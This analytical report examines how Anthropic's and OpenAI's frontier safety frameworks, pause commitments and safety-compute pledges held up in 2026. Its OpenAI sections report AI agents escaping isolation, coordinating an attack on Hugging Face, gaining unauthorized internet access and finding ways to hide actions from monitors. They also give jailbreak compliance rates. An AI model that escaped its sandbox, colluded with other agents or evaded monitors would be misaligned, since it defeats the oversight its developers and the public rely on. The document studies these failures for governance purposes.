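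But on May 14, shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could now meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal a model.

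Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it expected any harm to come mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

A critic could reply that Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks doesn't fully answer this. An insider who published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo the release, whereas it can often fix a jailbreak. Even if Anthropic was right about the risk, the timing was damaging, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that rewrites a standard just before applying it is correcting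 a mistake or avoiding an obligation.

### What replaced the pause clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these industry recommendations "unilaterally."

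| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| AI helps expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security close to RAND's level 4 |
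| AI systems have enough access and autonomy to carry out disastrous sabotage | Report on their abilities and behavior and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that they will not do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields, including AI itself | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment systematically and improve the search for jailbreaks | Make strong arguments covering misuse, theft, misaligned models and malicious insiders, up to and including the CEO |

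The policy no longer includes a general promise to stop, but an appendix on competitors commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
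- Its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not to delay while doing so.

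The table below compares the two policies when Anthropic has a highly capable model but lacks adequate safeguards.

| Anthropic's situation | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it contains the risk or loses the lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards and continue | No promise to delay |
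| It cannot tell | Pause | Use its best judgment |

Version 2 already allowed Anthropic to continue if a rival was careless, so the most important change is in the last row. Anthropic used to need evidence about its rivals to avoid a pause, but now it has to delay only if it has such evidence. Labs keep much of this information secret, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies.

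Neither promise to delay covers the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining its safeguards for those thresholds but does not say what it would do if the safeguards proved inadequate. Williams and Freund also found it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet its commitments.

### Reports and public goals

Version 3.0 introduced two other requirements, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it.

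Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a decision to continue relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

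Anthropic can therefore report that its models are dangerous and still release them. Williams and Freund doubted that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause. But they valued the reports because these cover models the public cannot use, and because no other frontier company explained its decisions in this structured way.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, one of which is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, since they saw only the internal version of the report.

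METR got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

The Roadmap is the most gradual part of the policy. Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, reports whether it has met them, and then sets new ones. It does not need to find that a model is dangerous before doing any of this. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it is going to miss it.

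One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists an original deadline of January 1, 2027, which the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting. By its own assessment, Anthropic finished on October 6, almost three months early. Other goals were less demanding, and one was only to launch a set of ambitious security projects. Anthropic had done so by April 2, just over five weeks after version 3.0 took effect.

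Unlike a ramp, neither version 3.0 of the policy nor the current version, 3.4, sets a minimum share of compute, money or staff for safety. Under the closest provision, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources." A lab could meet every goal on such a roadmap while the share of its resources devoted to safety fell. For example, if its total compute quadrupled in a year and the amount used for safety stayed the same, a safety share of 6% would shrink to 1.5%.

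Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. This would have made part of the Roadmap a promise about resources, at what they considered a relatively low cost.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote in its post on version 3.0 that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, Anthropic had more powerful models.

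Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertain results weakened the case for action, and American politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic said government action had been slow and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

Some safeguards for later levels might have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

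Anthropic argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund reported a further reason, which was that crossing a high threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic faced such a decision just before the rewrite. Version 2.2 required it to make a formal case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming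 harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. By then, Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop could not undo that choice when the company dropped the promise.

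Anthropic explicitly promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It put this promise at the start of the policy and the broad exception in a footnote. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, understated the earlier commitments to pause when he described them as "implied." Anthropic's defenders can argue that the company always called the policy a living document and that the pause was never unconditional, but Williams and Freund noted that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

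Their own reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. They saw three options for a company that could not implement adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option. They also pointed out that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards.

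This is a good argument for admitting that a company will not keep a promise, but it does not excuse making the promise. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If well-informed readers doubted the clause from the start, it can't have done much to reassure rivals, and the people who took the company at its word lost the most from the change.

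Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report. They thought Anthropic's argument about collective action should lead the company to push harder for regulation, since only regulation would bind its rivals.

### Crossing a threshold without a pause clause

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. After readers noted that version 3.0 did not mention the company's freedom to pause, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves it free not to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use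 it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic had most difficulty defining the threshold for automated AI research. Doubling the rate of progress might have meant doubling overall gains in capability or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the former. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company whose models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, has crossed the threshold. So has one that observes or expects

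P ≥ 2 × max(P₁, P₂),

where P is the current rate of AI progress, P₁ is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and P₂ is the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. If AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the threshold is not met. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

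A doubling means that a lab makes two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so a doubling would be 9², or 81-fold, growth. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to less than twofold acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. With the same ninefold baseline, that would be about 76-fold growth. Measurements of AI progress are probably not precise enough to distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold growth.

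Informed readers therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's published findings that it had. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in its study.

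In a November 10 filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Acting on a forecast is sensible because the usual measures show acceleration only after the research that caused it. But Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check the decision.

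Crossing the threshold required Anthropic to carry out the plans in its policy and report on them. It had to pause only if it had clear evidence that it had a lead or that every close rival had strong safeguards. Twenty days later, it announced the training delay and the 14-day waiting period described earlier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

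These steps have not become part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company is preparing a further proposal because it thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research.

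### Competition, vagueness or abruptness?

There are three possible explanations for the end of the pause clause. Anthropic may have found the required change too abrupt or its thresholds too vague, or it may have been unwilling to stop while competitors continued.

The evidence that abruptness was the problem is weak. In the one case where a threshold required new safeguards, Anthropic had prepared for months and met the requirement at a reasonable cost. When it explained the change, it did not say that it would struggle to change course quickly. It also still promises to halt development if it has a clear lead, which would be just as abrupt as the old pause. Anthropic does lend Cotra's concern some support when it argues for the Roadmap on the grounds that safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and is otherwise hard to prioritize. But the later levels, which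 would have demanded far more, never took effect, so it is unknown how Anthropic would have coped with them.

The repeated redefinitions of the research threshold show that vagueness was a real problem. It made it hard to establish that a threshold had been crossed, and it gave Anthropic room to revise its rules as it approached one. But vagueness does not explain why the company gave up the pause. Under version 2, when Anthropic was uncertain about biological weapons, it applied the safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Version 3.0 also did not make the requirements much clearer. It replaced lists of safeguards with "strong arguments," which Anthropic admitted developers might judge very differently.

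Competition explains the change best. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain regardless of what its rivals did, and made the more demanding ones depend on its rivals' actions. Both of its remaining promises to delay apply only when a delay is unlikely to let a less careful competitor pull ahead. Competition is also why impossible safeguards are a problem. A company that cannot build them can still keep its promise by not training the model, but its competitors will then train such models without it.

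Anthropic's preparations to sell shares showed the same pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. He also took it to mean that the company would lose to its rivals unless AI could improve AI. A month later Anthropic did slow down on its own, but only by six weeks. This probably did not threaten its position, since a lab with a lead of a few months can stay ahead after a delay that short.

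The evidence cannot show whether Anthropic mainly feared careless rivals or losing revenue, since either motive could explain most of version 3.0. The promise to delay while in the lead is slight evidence for the safety motive because keeping it would cost money, but the promise ends when Anthropic decides it no longer has the lead.

A gradual commitment would face the same competitive pressure, and Anthropic has not tested whether it could keep one. In early 2026, GovAI published the suggestion to set a minimum for safety staffing or investment, and none of the four later versions of Anthropic's policy includes it.

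## What happened when OpenAI reached a threshold

Anthropic dropped its pause clause before having to use it. OpenAI still had one in August 2026, when its tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced the next day that it was pausing some of its work on Astra. In September it halted training and testing of its most capable models.

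### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. The table gives the thresholds for cyberattacks. A "zero-day" in the table is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

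| Level | What the model can do | Required during development | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Security controls that meet the High standard, and protection against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard |
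| **Critical** | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

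The halt at the Critical level lasts only until OpenAI has specified its standards, so the company could end it by writing them. The separate rule about minimizing risk still applies after that, but in SaferAI's study OpenAI scored 10% or less for quantifying how well its protections must work. The company also judges its own compliance. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

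OpenAI prepared for the High level in advance. In December 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, after its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its safeguards with every launch since. This supports Painter's claim that a threshold gives a company something to prepare for. OpenAI was less prepared for Critical. The 2025 framework had no standard for that level, and OpenAI was still defining stronger security requirements for its research in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

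### From the break-in to the release of Astra

METR (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time.

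Astra took no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all internal work on the model except work that already met stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights.

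OpenAI acted before the evidence was conclusive, as Karnofsky's buffer calls for and as Anthropic had done with its biological threshold in 2025. But the framework requires OpenAI to stop all development of a Critical model until it has specified its standards, and OpenAI did not do so with Astra. The company could argue that it had not yet rated Astra Critical, or that its new security requirements were the missing standard. The announcement did not mention the requirement to stop development, so outsiders cannot tell which interpretation OpenAI relied on.

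On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. The company wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense, but some news coverage suggested that a pause was just beginning. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), for example, reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training.

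OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

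The same post said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra complied with the rest, about one in twelve, although separate classifiers also screen requests. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

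OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) referred to the launch. The release came at most five weeks after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical. The company initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

On August 7, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating on September 1, it reported no results from these groups, so readers could not compare its judgment with an outside assessment.

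### The halt in September

OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, once its new requirements were in place. A few weeks later, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a report in The Verge, says the halt began on September 20 and also covered evaluation and any use of those models with tools.

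During the halt, OpenAI rebuilt its training environment so that models work offline. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of weakness the agents found: ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had also resumed internal use of its most advanced models by the time it announced the restart on October 23.

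| What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July:** research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Jobs without that access | Varied by job | A review of each job, with changes where needed |
| **After the break-in:** reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Other training | Two weeks | Harder-to-escape research environments and wider monitoring |
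| **August 7:** Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Many jobs were still on hold on August 18 | Moving each job to a secure environment |
| **August:** a large training run for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| **September 20:** training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Test attacks on the new training environment | 11 days for training | Offline environments and fixes for the flaws |

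The September incident suggests that OpenAI was too confident when it restarted in August. It had said its network controls would prevent any single compromised job or service from giving a model unauthorized internet access. About three weeks after the restart, a configuration error gave a model that access. OpenAI detected and contained the problem, as a company with several layers of protection should, and considered it serious enough to stop.

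Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on a pilot review they had done of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

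### The threshold or the break-in?

OpenAI gave both reasons for its August slowdown. At a press briefing, it said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that the company described them as part of a general tightening of standards as models improve.

The timing suggests that the break-in mattered more for the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's September post, the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Neither post gives exact dates, but if the pause began in late July, it was nearly over when OpenAI first suspected that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that staff had told a security conference earlier that week that OpenAI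 was slowing its testing while it improved security.

The threshold clearly caused the narrower pause on August 7. It also led OpenAI to apply its strictest security requirements to Astra and to monitor the model whenever it used tools, instead of only during some training and tests. Many Astra jobs were still waiting to meet the new requirements 11 days later. But the July and September pauses, which stopped the most work, both followed incidents, and neither required anyone to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

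Nobody can say whether the threshold alone would have been enough, because by the time it had any effect, OpenAI was already rebuilding its security and facing public scrutiny, which made a further pause easier to justify. An incident can be enough without a threshold, since one led OpenAI to stop work in July. Painter had suggested using incident reports as triggers when capability tests became less informative, and this case supports the idea. An incident is much harder to explain away than an ambiguous test score. But a lab with only incident triggers waits until something has gone wrong, and the first sign may be an attack on another company.

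### How quickly did OpenAI move resources?

OpenAI announced in November that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

Building the safeguards took longer because OpenAI had to move its research jobs into secure environments, remove vulnerable shared services and train staff to respond to a new monitoring system. Under OpenAI's rules, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work. This matches Gilbert's distinction between money and routines, since leaders can order a stop in a day but engineers need weeks to build a new security process.

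Three weeks passed between the August 7 announcement and the restart of the large run. That is a short value for L, the time a lab needs to finish its safeguards in the earlier formula. A lab whose models gained 3 points a month would move only about 2 points closer to danger in three weeks. But OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since at least February and its research security since July, so a lab starting from nothing would need longer. The September incident also suggests that the work was not really finished.

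There is less evidence that OpenAI moved a large share of its resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs into the secure environments first, and according to Axios it devoted more compute to understanding how its models reason and act. OpenAI did not say how many people or chips it reassigned, or what share of its resources went to safety before and after.

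OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. If those models used 30% of a lab's research compute, monitoring would take another 6%, as much as Anthropic estimated for all its safety work in July. Unlike a single transfer of staff, this amount rises automatically as a lab runs more agents, so it works somewhat like a ramp. But monitoring would stop raising the safety share once it covered everything, and the compute would go to watching models rather than learning how to align them.

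The pauses therefore tested a promise about when OpenAI may train and use its models. Cotra was mainly concerned with shifts of compute to safety, such as a promise to move 30% of a lab's compute or OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, and the pauses did not test commitments of that kind. A lab can stop a training run by leaving chips idle, but it has to use chips to do useful alignment research.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for the thresholds. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI was breaking up the group that assessed catastrophic risks just before its framework faced its hardest test.

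### Did the pauses slow the company?

OpenAI's leaders describe the pauses as expensive. The August 18 post refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research," and the company's November proposal for shared thresholds cited the later pause as a competitive sacrifice. The only specific cost estimate is small. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack, an estimate that excludes the cost of delayed training.

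The delay appears to have been modest. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Astra did come out within weeks. Suppose that OpenAI's capabilities normally doubled every 182 days and that all progress stopped during both the two-week pause and the 11-day halt. After those 25 days the company would have been

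1 − 2^(−25/182) ≈ 9%

behind where it would otherwise have been. The true figure for those two pauses is probably lower, because other research continued.

Some skeptics think the pauses were a smaller sacrifice than they looked, or had other purposes. 刘 quoted online commenters who saw the August announcement as marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. People outside a lab would struggle to tell whether a pause was for safety or to hide a failed run. OpenAI was also short of compute. Siddiqui reported that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because existing customers were using Astra so heavily.

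The shortage does not explain the August slowdown, since customers did not yet have Astra. It could have reduced what OpenAI lost by halting in September, because chips not used for training might be able to serve customers. But OpenAI has not said that it did this, and the research model's internet access is a simpler explanation for the timing. A company that wanted an excuse to free up chips would also be unlikely to choose one that showed its new security had failed.

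OpenAI's account is somewhat more credible because the company was under financial pressure. Its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic, 刘 reported. OpenAI also considered defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) found, yet it limited access to the abilities those customers would most want. It may have hoped to win their trust this way, and a Critical rating also helps advertise a security product, but delaying training under such financial pressure was still a commercial risk.

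### Two readings of the same record

OpenAI's response is good evidence that a large lab can stop abruptly. The company stopped some work on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out Critical capability. It held back a large training run for future models and later halted its most capable models again, less than two months after the first announcement. No regulator ordered any of this, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime," ABC News reported. These events contradict the strongest version of Cotra's claim, that a big corporation cannot manage a sudden change.

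But OpenAI stopped only briefly, in the months after a public embarrassment, and no outside body had to agree that training was safe to resume. OpenAI strengthened its security requirements while its model was approaching the threshold, decided for itself that it had met them, and released the model within five weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the Critical levels, much as Anthropic had revised its standard just before applying it.

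The favorable reading is stronger on whether OpenAI was able to stop, but the critical reading is stronger on how long it would be willing to wait. Every safeguard OpenAI was waiting for was one its engineers could build in weeks. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it had to solve an open alignment problem before continuing, which might take years while its rivals kept training. They also show how important the decision to restart is. If OpenAI had needed an independent reviewer to approve the new controls in August, the reviewer might have found the weakness that its model exploited in September.

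### Rules for every frontier training run

OpenAI has since moved toward rules that do not depend on crossing a threshold. On September 28, while training was still on hold, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

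Such rules leave less room to argue about whether a particular model is Critical. They regulate how a lab trains its models but not how fast, so they are much weaker than the compute caps and waiting periods Westover wants. They also depend on the judgments he distrusts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that rigorous ones are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Unless OpenAI lets someone else assess the documents, it will still decide for itself when its training is safe enough to continue.

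## Can promises of resources be measured and kept?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources in AI safety in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work a fifth of the compute it had at the time. The team lasted less than a year, and people familiar with its work said it never received anything close to that amount.

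### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems of superalignment within four years, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period. The team, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale.

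*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a May 2024 Fortune article, cites six people familiar with the team who said its compute allocation never came near the promised 20%. They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage kept it from trying its more ambitious ideas.

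Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If so, the promise depended more on his influence than on anything OpenAI had published.

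Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply don't mention the 20%.

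The sources were anonymous, and none gave a figure for what the team received. They had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back equity from former employees who criticized it. Leike's public complaint confirms a shortage but not its size. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing that figure, but it did not respond to Kahn's questions.

### A fifth of what?

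OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount rather than a share of whatever it would own later. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate even that amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Any fixed amount becomes a smaller share as a company grows. If a lab promises a fraction p of its present compute each year, and its total compute grows by a factor G every year, the promised amount after t years is a share of

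s(t) = p / G^t.

OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The table assumes that OpenAI's compute has tripled every year since the promise, which is only a rough guide because spending and computing power do not grow at exactly the same rate.

| Meaning of the promise | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
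|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount in each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount in each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could have kept its promise under any of the three meanings with less than 1% of its compute in July 2026. Keeping the share at 20% would have required 27 times as much compute for safety as in July 2023. A fixed commitment would have shrunk even more as a share of the total at Anthropic, whose spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to spend that year's entire compute budget on safety every year, keeping the promise would now take about 1% of its compute spending.

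OpenAI might argue that it has not broken the promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027. On the most generous reading, the promise adds up to 80% of one year's use of the 2023 compute, and OpenAI could supply all of that in the final year with about 3% of what it has now. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, so the company could count work outside Superalignment. But the announcement presented the compute and the new team as parts of one effort. Few readers in 2023 would have expected OpenAI to refuse the team's requests for chips and make up the difference years later.

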